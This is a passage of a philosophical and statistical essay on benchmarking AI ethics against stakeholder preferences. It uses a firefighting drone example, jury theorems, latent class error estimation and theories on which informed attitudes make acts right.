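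Passing the check proves much less. Statins reduce both cholesterol and deaths, but combined hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol and increases heart disease, according to *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*. Likewise, a formula that works where everyone agrees could fail where spraying and waiting both do serious harm, and those are the cases for which the engineer wanted a standard. The check is also partly circular. An engineer usually recognises an uncontested case because people give the same answer, so the check compares some people's choices with nearly everyone's. It therefore could not detect an error that nearly everyone makes, though this doesn't make the answers doubtful.

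### Scoring against a standard that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the engineer somehow knew how often the stakeholders' standard was right. Each test case has one right option and one wrong one. The drone picks the right option in 90% of cases and the standard does in 80%, and their errors are independent, so the drone errs equally often whether the standard is right or wrong. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and they agree in these cases too, because each has only one wrong option. The drone's score, which is how often it agrees with the standard, is therefore 74%.

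| System | Right answers | Score against the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the standard | 90% | 74% |
| Is always right | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the standard | 80% | 100% |

The system with the fewest right answers gets the highest score. The perfect system loses marks wherever the standard is wrong, although those are the cases in which stakeholders could learn from it. Any score above 80% shows that a system shares some of the standard's errors. Shared errors are a particular danger when developers build a system from the same choices that the evaluator uses as the answer key. For instance, Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system would probably score well if tested against the Moral Machine answers, even in cases where the visitors were wrong.

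An engineer who knows the standard's accuracy can correct for it if the errors are independent. With *a* for the system's accuracy, *p* for the standard's and *g* for their rate of agreement,

g = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p), so a = (g + p − 1) / (2p − 1).

If the system's errors are independent of the standard's, a score of 74% recovers the system's accuracy of 90% (0.54 / 0.6). If they aren't independent, the same score is consistent with any accuracy from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the standard's mistakes the system shares.

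An imperfect standard can also lead an engineer to make a good system worse. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) deals with calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Adjusting a system until its confidence matches its rate of agreement with human labellers can worsen its calibration to the true answers. If the drone in the example is 90% confident in each choice, its confidence needs no correction, because it is right 90% of the time. But an engineer who trusted the standard would see only 74% agreement and lower the drone's confidence to 74%.

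### Estimating errors when nobody has the right answers

Statisticians can sometimes work out how accurate a standard is without knowing any of the right answers, using latent class models, which treat the true answer as an unobserved category. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, considered two tests of unknown accuracy, given to the same people in two populations. In each population, researchers can count how many people test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four proportions sum to one, so each population provides three independent proportions, for a total of six. These can be enough to determine the six unknowns, which are each test's rates of missed cases and false alarms and each population's rate of disease.

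The method makes three assumptions, which *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* sets out for tests on animals. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, and each test must work equally well in both. The tests must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once an animal's infection status is known, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other.

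Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied the idea to errors in patients' records. Their method estimates each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unavailable. The procedure starts with a guess at the right answers, for example whatever most observers said. It then estimates each observer's error rates from those answers, uses the error rates to give better observers more weight, revises the answers, and repeats until the results settle. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, gives the probability of all the recorded answers *y* as

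p(y) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ).

Here πₖ is the proportion of cases whose true answer is *k*, and θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ) is the chance that observer *j* gives the recorded answer for case *i* when the true answer is *k*. Multiplying the observers' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer.

Agreement between judges can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose three firefighters, Ann, Ben and Cal, each judge whether to spray or wait at the same several hundred fires. Assume that they err independently, that each does better than chance, and that each is as accurate when spraying is right as when waiting is right. Let *c* be twice a firefighter's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For any two of them, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their values of *c*. Ann and Ben agree on 74% of fires, Ann and Cal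 on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that include Ann and dividing by the third gives her *c* squared, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Her *c* is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cal.

Suppose instead that Ben and Cal trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Ann is still right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of theirs, so she agrees with each of them in 74% of fires. The calculation now gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Cal and only 74% for Ann. In the table, a system that copies the standard also scores 100%, and a better system that doesn't copy it scores 74%.

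*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) notes that independence often fails in medicine because different tests measure the same substance in the body. Ignoring this dependence can bias the estimates of accuracy. Some models allow for it, but the analyst needs to know which tests depend on one another, ideally from understanding how the tests work.

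Moral judgements are even less likely to meet the assumption. People pick up their moral views from the same families, professions and public arguments, so if they are wrong, they will often be wrong together. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal all go by their department's view, and match it in 90%, 80% and 70% of fires. If they depart from it independently, they agree with one another as often as in the first example, and the method again gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. But if the department's view is right in only 60% of fires, and their departures are unrelated to whether it is right, their real accuracies are 58%, 56% and 54%.

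An engineer couldn't tell from their answers which of these stories is true. The method would produce accuracy estimates even if there were no right answers about the fires, because it fits whatever hidden category best explains the pattern of agreement. Applied to moral labels, it could identify careless respondents and recover a shared opinion behind inconsistent answers, but the answers alone can't establish whether that opinion is right.

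### From what people say to what ought to be done

Some critics think that using people's answers as the key is a mistake in logic, however accurate the answers are. LaCroix and Luccioni make this objection to using the Moral Machine data as a benchmark. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. The data describe what people say they would want a driverless car to do.
2. An answer key for ethics has to state what the car ought to do.
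3. No claim about what ought to be done follows from a description of what people want.
4. Anyone who uses the data as an answer key therefore derives an "ought" from an "is", which is a fallacy.
5. The score measures how well the car's decisions match the average opinion of a particular group of people.

They imagine a company advertising its car as more ethical than a competitor's after it scores highly on this benchmark. The score doesn't imply that the car is ethical. This argument doesn't depend on their separate claim that ethics benchmarks presuppose moral facts, because a description of opinions would still only describe opinions even if moral facts existed.

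The objection applies even if the website asked what the car "should" do, so that the answers are moral judgements and already contain an "ought". "Most visitors think the car should spare the child" is still a statement about the visitors, and someone can consistently accept it while denying that the car should spare the child. Moral judgements may nevertheless be more relevant data than preferences.

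LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, locates the step from "is" to "ought" in Noothigattu and colleagues' proposal to automate decisions with data from the Moral Machine. One of the Moral Machine's creators says it was originally meant only to describe people's preferences, but he and two of his colleagues also helped write the proposal.

The third step of the argument is correct, but it only rules out reasoning that starts from descriptions alone. Consider this version:

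- Most stakeholders would have the drone spray in this fire.
- In fires of this kind, what most stakeholders would have the drone do is right.
- Therefore, it is right for the drone to spray in this fire.

This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The second line is a bridge premise, the extra claim needed to get from what people prefer to what is right or acceptable. Adding it removes the fallacy, but the conclusion is only as credible as the bridge premise. Doctors who prescribed the arrhythmia drugs to save lives also reasoned validly, but they relied on the false premise that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths.

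LaCroix and Luccioni partly allow for this reply. They write that the claim to be ethical depends on "how good of a proxy" the survey data are, and they judge intuitions about moral dilemmas to be a poor one. They support this by analogy, saying that hand-written labels are a poor proxy for the complexity of images and standardised tests a poor proxy for intelligence. The analogy is a reason for caution, but it can't show how often the intuitions are wrong, and nobody has a way to count. LaCroix and Luccioni also grant that someone could benchmark a system against social conventions. An engineer who only wants to know whether the drone does what local people expect needs no bridge premise, but shouldn't present the result as a measure of ethics.

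The objection is therefore best taken as a demand that evaluators state their bridge premise and defend it. They can't defend it as medical researchers would, by counting deaths, and have to argue for it instead. There are four main candidates:

- Preferences are evidence. Stakeholders are right often enough that a match with their preferences makes it more likely that the behaviour is right.
- Preferences constitute rightness. The behaviour is right because stakeholders prefer it, perhaps on the condition that they are well informed.
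- Stakeholders have authority. They are entitled to decide how the system behaves, so it ought to follow their preferences even when they choose badly.
- There is no alternative. An evaluator has to use some standard, and nothing better is available.

The choice between them changes what a score means. Suppose the drone matches its stakeholders' preferences in 90% of cases. If those preferences are evidence of what is right, and are correct in 80% of cases, the drone is right in between 70% and 90% of cases and shares at least some of the stakeholders' mistakes. If the preferences are what makes a decision right, the drone is right in 90% of cases, apart from errors in recording the preferences and fitting the formula. If the stakeholders have authority, the drone did as they wished in 90% of cases, but the score doesn't show whether they chose well.

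The lack of an alternative is a reason to use preference data, but the fire department still doesn't know what the 90% means. Before the arrhythmia trial, doctors had no death rates for the new drugs, so they had to judge them by their effect on heartbeats, and they were still misled.

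## Preferences as evidence of what is right

An imperfect medical test is useful if its results are right more often than chance. Someone who treats stakeholders' preferences as evidence makes a similar claim about people's answers:

1. Some answers to the question of how the drone should behave are better than others.
2. People who consider the question pick the better answer more often than chance.
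3. Their errors are at least partly independent of one another.
4. Many people's pooled answers are therefore more accurate than one person's, and a match with them makes it more likely that the drone chose rightly.

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested that an aggregate of many people's moral views might be better than any individual's. They were replying to the worry that machines which learn ethics from human judgements could at best become as good as humans. One reason they gave is that each person's "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" would be "washed out in the aggregate". Idiosyncratic mistakes are ones that other people don't share, so the suggestion depends on people's errors being independent. Conitzer (2023) repeated the point in lecture slides without that qualification.

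Others have built on the idea. Noothigattu and colleagues quote it and add that their voting system could give ethicists preliminary guidance, which makes sense only if people's opinions are evidence about ethics. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) look for ways of combining preferences that come as close as possible to an approximate ground-truth principle, and suggest that their results could help set ethical benchmarks. They prove that many well-known voting rules select the same option under certain models of voters' preferences. The choice of rule then matters less, but the option selected could still be wrong.

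An engineer who says there is no ground truth because no answer is correct can't justify pooling votes as a way to find the correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that people who want stakeholders to set the norms for AI often start by doubting that moral questions have right answers, but this argument assumes that they do. The assumption is weaker than moral realism, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the right answers could be moral facts that a society has constructed, provided they exist before the vote.

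### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for pooling goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote between two options, one right and one wrong. Each person picks the right one with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and their votes are independent. The theorem states that the probability of a correct majority rises with *n* and approaches 1. That probability is

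P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every whole number *k* from (n + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) uses an example in which each juror is right 60% of the time. With three jurors, the probability that all are right is 0.216 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Pooling also amplifies a tendency to be wrong, so if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

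The 98% is a forecast made before the votes are counted. Once the result is known, the margin matters too. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* presents a theorem about how strongly a majority vote indicates that the better policy won. In the simplest case, both options start out equally likely to be right, and voters are independent and 60% accurate. Each vote for spraying then multiplies the odds that spraying is right by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for waiting divides them by 1.5. A vote of 56 to 45 for spraying makes it about 99% likely to be right, while a vote of 51 to 50 makes it 60% likely, the same as asking one person. An answer key that records only the winner omits this difference.

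Condorcet compared the majority with individuals who are all equally accurate. Conitzer and colleagues hope, more ambitiously, that the aggregate might beat any individual, but this fails if some people are much better judges than others. If one firefighter is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The fire department would do better to follow the best judge, if it knew who that was. Steingrüber and Baum point out that the theorem would also support a vote among experts alone.

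### Errors that people share

People's errors can be correlated even if nobody influences anyone else's vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters share evidence, language and ways of thinking, and that conditions such as noise or heat can affect everyone's judgement at once. Most visitors to the Moral Machine probably answered alone, but they all saw the same kind of picture and the same question. If the pictures made some morally important fact easy to overlook, many visitors would have overlooked it.

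The pairwise correlation ρ measures how far two people tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. Where every pair has the same correlation, the share of correct answers among *n* people is as unpredictable as it would be among

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. It can never exceed 1/ρ, so at this correlation the 1.3 million visitors in Noothigattu and colleagues' data would also count as about ten.

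The majority may do even worse than ten independent people would. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models voters who sometimes follow an opinion leader and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two voters is the square of the probability that a voter follows the leader, so a correlation of 0.1 means that each voter follows the leader about 32% of the time. Suppose the voters and the leader are each right 60% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by judging alone and judging correctly, which happens 0.68 × 0.6 ≈ 41% of the time. The majority of a large group will then almost certainly be wrong.

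| Number of voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, correlation of 0.1 through a leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 61% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 60% |

When a group has a leader, 11 members do better than 1,001, because the larger group reproduces the leader's opinion more faithfully, including the leader's mistakes. Karge gives a threshold for the correlation between voters, below which a large group is still almost certain to be right. For voters with 60% accuracy, the threshold is about 0.028. Partly independent errors therefore do not guarantee that pooled answers are more accurate than a single one.

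Other kinds of shared influence do less damage. Suppose that firefighters' common training guides them well in 80% of fires, where each is right 70% of the time, and misleads them in the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. Their judgments are otherwise independent. Each firefighter is right in 62% of fires overall, and the correlation between two of them is about 0.11, close to that in the table. But the majority of a large group is right in about 80% of fires, because it fails only where the training misleads. Adding more firefighters with the same training would never raise that figure above 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general theorem in which larger groups are more reliable, but only up to a limit set by their shared circumstances.

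A large group can thus be right 60% or 80% of the time with the same correlation. To tell which, an engineer would need to know how often the shared influence misleads people, and that requires knowing the right answers.

### Whether people are better than chance

The votes can't show whether people are competent either. A split of 61 to 40 is typical when 101 independent people are each right 60% of the time, but it is also typical when they are each right 40% of the time, in which case the majority is wrong. An engineer who sees 61 votes for spraying and 40 for waiting can't tell which case applies. Statisticians face the same ambiguity when they use latent class methods to estimate error rates, and they usually resolve it by assuming that people do better than chance.

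Condorcet's theorem assumes that each person is more likely than not to be right. Any insight into a question should make a person more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time, but prejudice and self-interest can make them less accurate. Majorities of free citizens in many societies accepted slavery. A pollster who surveyed them and applied the theorem would have concluded that slavery was almost certainly permissible, and a larger sample would have increased the pollster's confidence. The people surveyed had grown up with slavery and many profited from it, so their errors were neither independent nor random.

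Large majorities once accepted slavery, and large majorities now condemn it. They can't both be right, so even someone who doubts that we can know which side is wrong must accept that at least one violated Condorcet's conditions. Disagreements between present-day parliaments over active euthanasia raise the same difficulty, unless the right law depends on local circumstances.

Someone who relies on the jury theorem therefore has to give reasons for thinking that its conditions hold for the question at hand, although none of this shows how often majorities go wrong. Philosophers face a similar demand when they use intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence. Alvin Goldman used the theorem to defend this practice in 2010. Palmira replies in *How to Condorcet a Goldman* that all of the theorem's original conditions are unrealistic for intuitions.

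A defender could restrict the claim to questions on which bias is unlikely. People who compare chemical damage with fire damage in an unnamed neighbourhood have no obvious reason to favour either. Visitors to the Moral Machine also chose between people of different social status, where prejudice is much more likely, and an evaluator could leave those answers out. But the restriction would exclude many cases where one group's interests conflict with another's, which are often the cases an evaluator of ethical behaviour cares about most. It also relies on the evaluator to recognise prejudice, and most slaveholders didn't regard their own views as prejudiced.

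A more precise approach is to look for specific influences on people's answers that have nothing to do with what is right. Conitzer and colleagues note that two descriptions of the same dilemma can produce consistently different responses. Collecting more answers doesn't remove this kind of error, because everyone who reads the same description is influenced in the same direction. But an engineer can detect it without knowing the right answer. Suppose that 30% of people switch between spraying and waiting when the engineer describes the same outcome in terms of houses saved instead of houses lost. If the right option is the same under both descriptions, everyone who switches gives one wrong answer out of two, so at least 15% of all the answers are wrong.

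Hill and Garner's *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* identifies conformity as another such influence. It argues that a majority among people who signal their virtue isn't good evidence for a moral claim, because people are very conformist in the situations where they do this. An engineer could reduce this problem by collecting answers in private. But removing the known influences doesn't establish that people are right more often than chance, since a slaveholder could have given the same answer in private as in public, however the question was worded.

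### The parallel with welfare economics

The remaining reply is to test people on uncontested cases and, if they do well, trust them on others. Economists and philosophers have examined this idea closely in a related debate about whether people's preferences show what is good for them. Cost-benefit analysis judges policies partly by what people would pay for the results. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that people sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they hold false beliefs, and sometimes aren't pursuing their own interests. They therefore reject the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, and make the weaker claim that preferences are reliable evidence of welfare under certain conditions. Fumagalli (2025) defends the view they reject, but only for informed preferences, in *A Defence of Informed Preference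 Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions from Hausman's later work under which people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them. They must have true beliefs about the options, be competent judges of what is good for them, and be choosing for their own good. Hersch imagines someone who knowingly drinks poisoned water because nothing else will convince the authorities that the supply for millions of people is contaminated. Her beliefs are true and she knows that death is bad for her, but she is not choosing for her own good, so her choice is no evidence that the water is good for her.

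To find out when the conditions hold, Hausman relies on platitudes, for example that enjoyment makes people's lives better and illness makes them worse. If people choose well by these standards, a policymaker can trust their choices in similar cases that no platitude covers. Hersch grants this extrapolation for the sake of argument but objects that other measures, such as life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy, also fit the platitudes. If a policy looks good on one measure and bad on another, the platitudes give no reason to trust people's choices over the other measures.

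The objection is at least as strong for the drone. Suppose one option does more chemical damage than another and also lets more land burn. Almost everyone would reject it, including someone who cares only about the chemical and someone who cares only about the fire. These two people would both get a perfect score on a test made up of such cases, yet they would give opposite answers whenever the drone had to accept more of one kind of damage to avoid the other. The engineer wants to know whether people can weigh the two kinds of damage against each other, and the easy cases test only whether they recognise damage as bad.

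A defender could include easy cases that do require weighing, such as one where using a tiny amount of the chemical would save a whole street. These cases would expose the person who cares only about the chemical. But a wide range of weights would still all give the obvious answers to these cases and differ from one another on the contested fires.

### Judging what should happen to strangers

Hausman and McPherson's conditions concern people's judgements about their own lives, but stakeholders who judge the drone are often deciding what should happen to other people. Some of the conditions apply better than others to those decisions.

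Here too, stakeholders need true beliefs. The engineer can check what they believe about factual questions, such as whether the retardant is toxic to children, and correct any mistakes. The engineer can also fill gaps in the descriptions, for instance by stating which households the chemical damage affects.

Moral questions also require competence, but there is less reason to expect people to have it. People learn about their own good from experience. Someone who buys uncomfortable shoes soon finds out and can choose better next time. A visitor to the Moral Machine who wrongly chose to sacrifice one stranger for another had no similar way to find out. Moral argument can change people's minds, and hearing from those affected may show them something they had missed, but neither signals a mistake as clearly as physical discomfort does.

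When preferences are used as evidence of what is right, the condition that people aim at their own good has to be replaced. If a householder wants the drone to spray because her house is next to the fire, her preference is good evidence of what would benefit her, but much weaker evidence about whether that benefit justifies contaminating her neighbour's garden. For her preference to be good evidence about that, she would have to set her own interests aside, or at least give her neighbour's interests their due weight. Having a stake in the outcome may make her a worse judge of what the drone ought to do, even though it makes her a better judge of her own good.

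Pooling preferences doesn't remove the problem if people answer different questions. Suppose waiting is the right response to a fire, and 100 residents vote. Forty live next to the fire and vote to spray for their own sake. The other 60 try to judge what is right, and 60% of them succeed, so 36 vote to wait and 24 to spray. Spraying wins by 64 to 36, although most of those who tried to judge what is right voted to wait.

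An engineer could ask residents how each outcome would affect them and, separately, what they think the drone ought to do. The answers about their own lives would come closer to meeting Hausman and McPherson's conditions, and the engineer could learn something from them about who gains and who loses. But the engineer would still need to know how much one household's loss should count against another's, which residents' preferences about their own lives can't determine.

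## Preferences as what makes a judgement right

The right way to weigh one household's loss against another's may be the way people would choose, at least if they knew the facts and thought them through. An engineer who takes this view doesn't have to show that stakeholders are good at detecting moral facts, because their attitudes are part of what makes the drone's choice right. If the right weights are instead independent of what people want, residents' preferences can't reveal them.

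The view is also a reply to LaCroix and Luccioni's argument against ethics benchmarks, which they make alongside their objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is".

### Whether a benchmark needs moral facts

Their argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare with a system's outputs.
2. In ethics, the correct answers would have to be moral facts, and researchers would need some way of knowing them.
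3. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral facts.
4. Researchers who present a benchmark score as a measure of ethics therefore take for granted something they are not entitled to assume.

The third step is true. Moral realists hold that "murder is wrong" reports a fact, regardless of anyone's opinions or customs. Error theorists agree that moral claims try to report such facts, but think there are none, and that all moral claims are therefore false. Non-cognitivists think moral claims don't report anything. Emotivists, for example, take "murder is wrong" to express a feeling, which can't be true or false.

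But LaCroix and Luccioni's argument doesn't support their conclusion that an ethics benchmark is impossible. If nobody knows whether moral facts exist, it is also unknown whether such a benchmark is possible. They add that it would be impossible even if moral realism were true, because the world contains endless rare situations and no set of test cases can cover them all. This limits how far a score generalises, but the same limit applies to every test that relies on a sample of cases, including a test of a car's brakes.

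LaCroix and Luccioni also consider the objection that an answer key for ethics may not need moral facts, since a vision system can learn to tell unicorns from horses although unicorns don't exist. They reply that the unicorn labels describe real pictures, and that people broadly agree about what counts as a unicorn. Without moral facts, they argue, data could be accurate only about things like preferences and conventions. But nearly everyone also agrees that the drone must not spray a crowded food court where nothing is burning, and it isn't obvious why agreement is enough for the unicorn labels but not for this judgement.

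LaCroix has a separate reason for thinking that trolley-style dilemmas lack right answers, based on how philosophers use them. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion, a subject on which readers are more likely to have firm views than on trolleys. On LaCroix's account, such a case supports only the conditional conclusion that if you have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. He therefore calls it a category mistake to test a car on whether it resolves the dilemma correctly. But the purpose of a case doesn't settle whether it has an answer. LaCroix allows in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as a test if someone established that a particular moral theory was correct. Fires near houses are also not thought experiments, so his claim about the purpose of dilemmas doesn't apply to them.

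LaCroix also imagines an anti-realist who argues that, if there are no moral facts, social acceptability is the closest thing to ethical behaviour that anyone can measure, so the Moral Machine survey data are the correct tool. LaCroix calls this true but beside the point, since his complaint is that researchers present a sociological fact as an ethical one.

A defender of the data could go further and question the argument's second step. LaCroix and Luccioni take moral facts to be independent of people's views, but some facts depend on those views. A dish is delicious because people enjoy it, and there is no further fact about deliciousness that they might all have missed. If rightness is similar, some sociological facts are also ethical facts.

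### Theories on which attitudes make things right

Philosophers call these theories response-dependence accounts. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* explains that they identify moral facts with facts about our responses, but that their defenders rarely count all our actual responses. For example, a resident who thinks the retardant is plain water may want the drone to spray everywhere, but her mistake can't make that right.

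In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine everything vividly (Firth's word is "omnipercipient"), has no personal interest in the matter, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth specified nonmoral facts because it would be circular to define rightness by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right. In the drone's case, the observer would know what the chemical does to each garden and what the fire does to each house, and wouldn't own any of the gardens or houses.

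Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values as exactly the things that we, rather than a perfect observer, would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when people imagine the thing as fully as possible. A householder may want the drone to save her house at any cost and yet wish that she cared more about her neighbours. Her survey answer would then record what she wants rather than what she values.

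Lewis's theory covers what is valuable in general, which doesn't by itself determine which actions are right. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes him as calling consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, "all wrong as everyday ethics". An engineer who knew exactly which outcomes people value would still have to decide what the drone may do to bring them about.

Michael Smith applies the idea directly to rightness in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He tries to reconcile three claims: that moral judgements express beliefs, that people who make them are normally motivated to act on them, and that motivation requires desire. His solution is that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to principles of reason. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain when you can is desirable,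 other things being equal. If this is a principle of reason, anyone who sees the pain but has no desire to relieve it is being irrational.

Smith admits that there may be no such principles. In that case, he writes, all moral judgements are strictly speaking false, unless we revise our idea of rightness, for example by letting it vary with people's dispositions. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) discusses the same difficulty for dispositional theories generally. If not everyone is disposed to respond to the same things, a theory that defines value by what "we" respond to may imply that nothing is valuable. A relativist version avoids this by making value relative to particular people or groups.

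### From quick answers to informed attitudes

Only the crudest of these theories would make stakeholders' recorded answers right by definition. The others refer to what people would want if they were informed, impartial or fully rational, but the data record what people actually chose, often quickly and from a short description.

An engineer who wanted to get closer to those conditions would need to inform residents by showing them the damage household by household, correcting their factual mistakes, and helping them learn something of what each outcome is like, perhaps from people who have lived through a fire and others who have lived on contaminated land. To encourage reflection, the engineer could repeat the questions some weeks later, point out answers that conflict, and let people revise them. To encourage impartiality, the engineer could hide which house belongs to the respondent,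 or ask people to answer as if they were equally likely to live in any of the houses.

The Moral Machine met these conditions unevenly. Its characters were strangers, so most visitors had little personal interest in who survived. But visitors saw each dilemma only as a picture on a screen, and learned only what types of character would die and a few facts about the crossing. The donors, recipients and volunteers who answered questions for 412 Food Rescue knew far more about the decisions, but also had more to gain or lose from them. Similarly, the people who know best what it is like to live under the drone's flight path have a personal interest because their houses are there. It is hard to find respondents who, like Firth's observer, have the knowledge without the interest.

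Better elicitation can reveal how unstable quick answers are. Suppose 70 of 100 residents favour spraying after reading two sentences about a fire, but only 45 of them favour it after a day of briefings. If the majority's actual preferences make a choice right, spraying stopped being right during that day. If informed preferences make it right, 45 is probably closer to the true figure, but another day of briefings might bring the number back to 70.

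On these theories too, a survey is therefore only evidence of what is right. The standard is no longer an independent moral fact, but it still can't be observed, because it is what people would want under conditions that nobody has ever been in. An engineer can study part of the gap between what people want now and what they would want under those conditions by informing some respondents and not others, which is an advantage over realism, but can't make any respondent omniscient.

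### Resignation, cruelty and disagreement

Even accurate information might not correct some preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that people stop wanting what they think they can't have, without noticing why. He used them to argue against utilitarians who measure welfare by how far people get what they want.

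In the invented example used earlier, residents gave chemical damage a weight of −0.6 and fire damage a weight of −0.4. If spraying a fire causes 6 units of chemical damage and 1 of fire damage, and waiting causes 8 units of fire damage, then spraying scores −4.0 and waiting −3.2, so the drone should wait. Suppose that people in a poorer district have lived beside a polluting factory for decades, have given up hope of clean soil, and give chemical damage a weight of only −0.2. Spraying there scores −1.6 and waiting still scores −3.2, so the drone should spray. An evaluator who used each district's own weights would therefore mark the drone down unless it caused more pollution in the poorer district than in the first.

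Someone who treats preferences as evidence can call the second district's answers biased. Someone who thinks preferences make a choice right can say this only by adding a condition that excludes those answers. Lewis's condition helps if the residents have never known clean soil and can't imagine living with it, but not if they remember it well and have stopped caring. A theorist could add that a preference doesn't count if it arose from a lack of options, but this would exclude too much. Someone who takes up chess after an injury rules out football has also adapted to a lack of options, and most people would think her love of chess should count.

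Cruel preferences raise a harder problem, because information and reflection may not remove them. A community could know all the facts, picture the suffering accurately and, after long reflection, still want the drone to let a despised minority's houses burn. Allan Gibbard gives a similar example involving one person, an ideally coherent Caligula who consistently aims at other people's suffering.

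The theories lead to different verdicts. Firth's observer is dispassionate, which excludes anyone moved by hatred, but perhaps not someone who calmly prefers a world without the minority. Requiring the observer to be benevolent would exclude that person too, but only by writing a moral principle into the definition. Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but concedes that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying it. On Smith's theory, the community is irrational if a principle of reason requires people to relieve suffering. A relativist has to say that letting the houses burn is right relative to the community and wrong relative to the minority.

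Most people will be more confident that the community is wrong than that any of these theories is right. That is a strong reason to reject the simple version, in which whatever stakeholders want is right. It is a weaker reason to reject Smith's version, which could also imply that the community is wrong, but only if the principles of reason exist. For an engineer, this means a stable and well-informed answer may still be terrible.

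Ideal advisers might also disagree without any of them being cruel. One fully informed and impartial adviser may care most about the worst-off household, while another cares about the total damage. Suppose such advisers would all agree on 70 of 100 test fires. The drone matches them in 68 of those 70 and sides with the majority in 22 of the other 30, so it agrees with the majority in 90% of the fires. But if a choice is right only when all ideal advisers would make it, only 70 fires have a right answer. The drone was right in 68 of them, or about 97%, and the other 30 can't be used to judge its ethics. A vote among the advisers would produce an answer for those 30, but nothing in the theories of Firth, Lewis or Smith makes the majority's answer right.

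### Objections to idealisation

Some philosophers doubt that the idea of a fully informed person makes sense. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining a person's good by what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. In one of his examples, a person would have to experience many possible first kisses to know what each would be like, but after the first she could no longer experience the others as someone who had never kissed anyone. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the same ideal of surveying all one's possible lives. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

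These objections concern what is good for a person, but they also apply to the drone's case. Someone who has lost a house to fire and someone who never has may see the same risk differently, and no one can have both points of view at once. But the objection is weaker against modest theories. An engineer who compares spraying with waiting only needs people to understand the outcomes of both, not every life they could lead.

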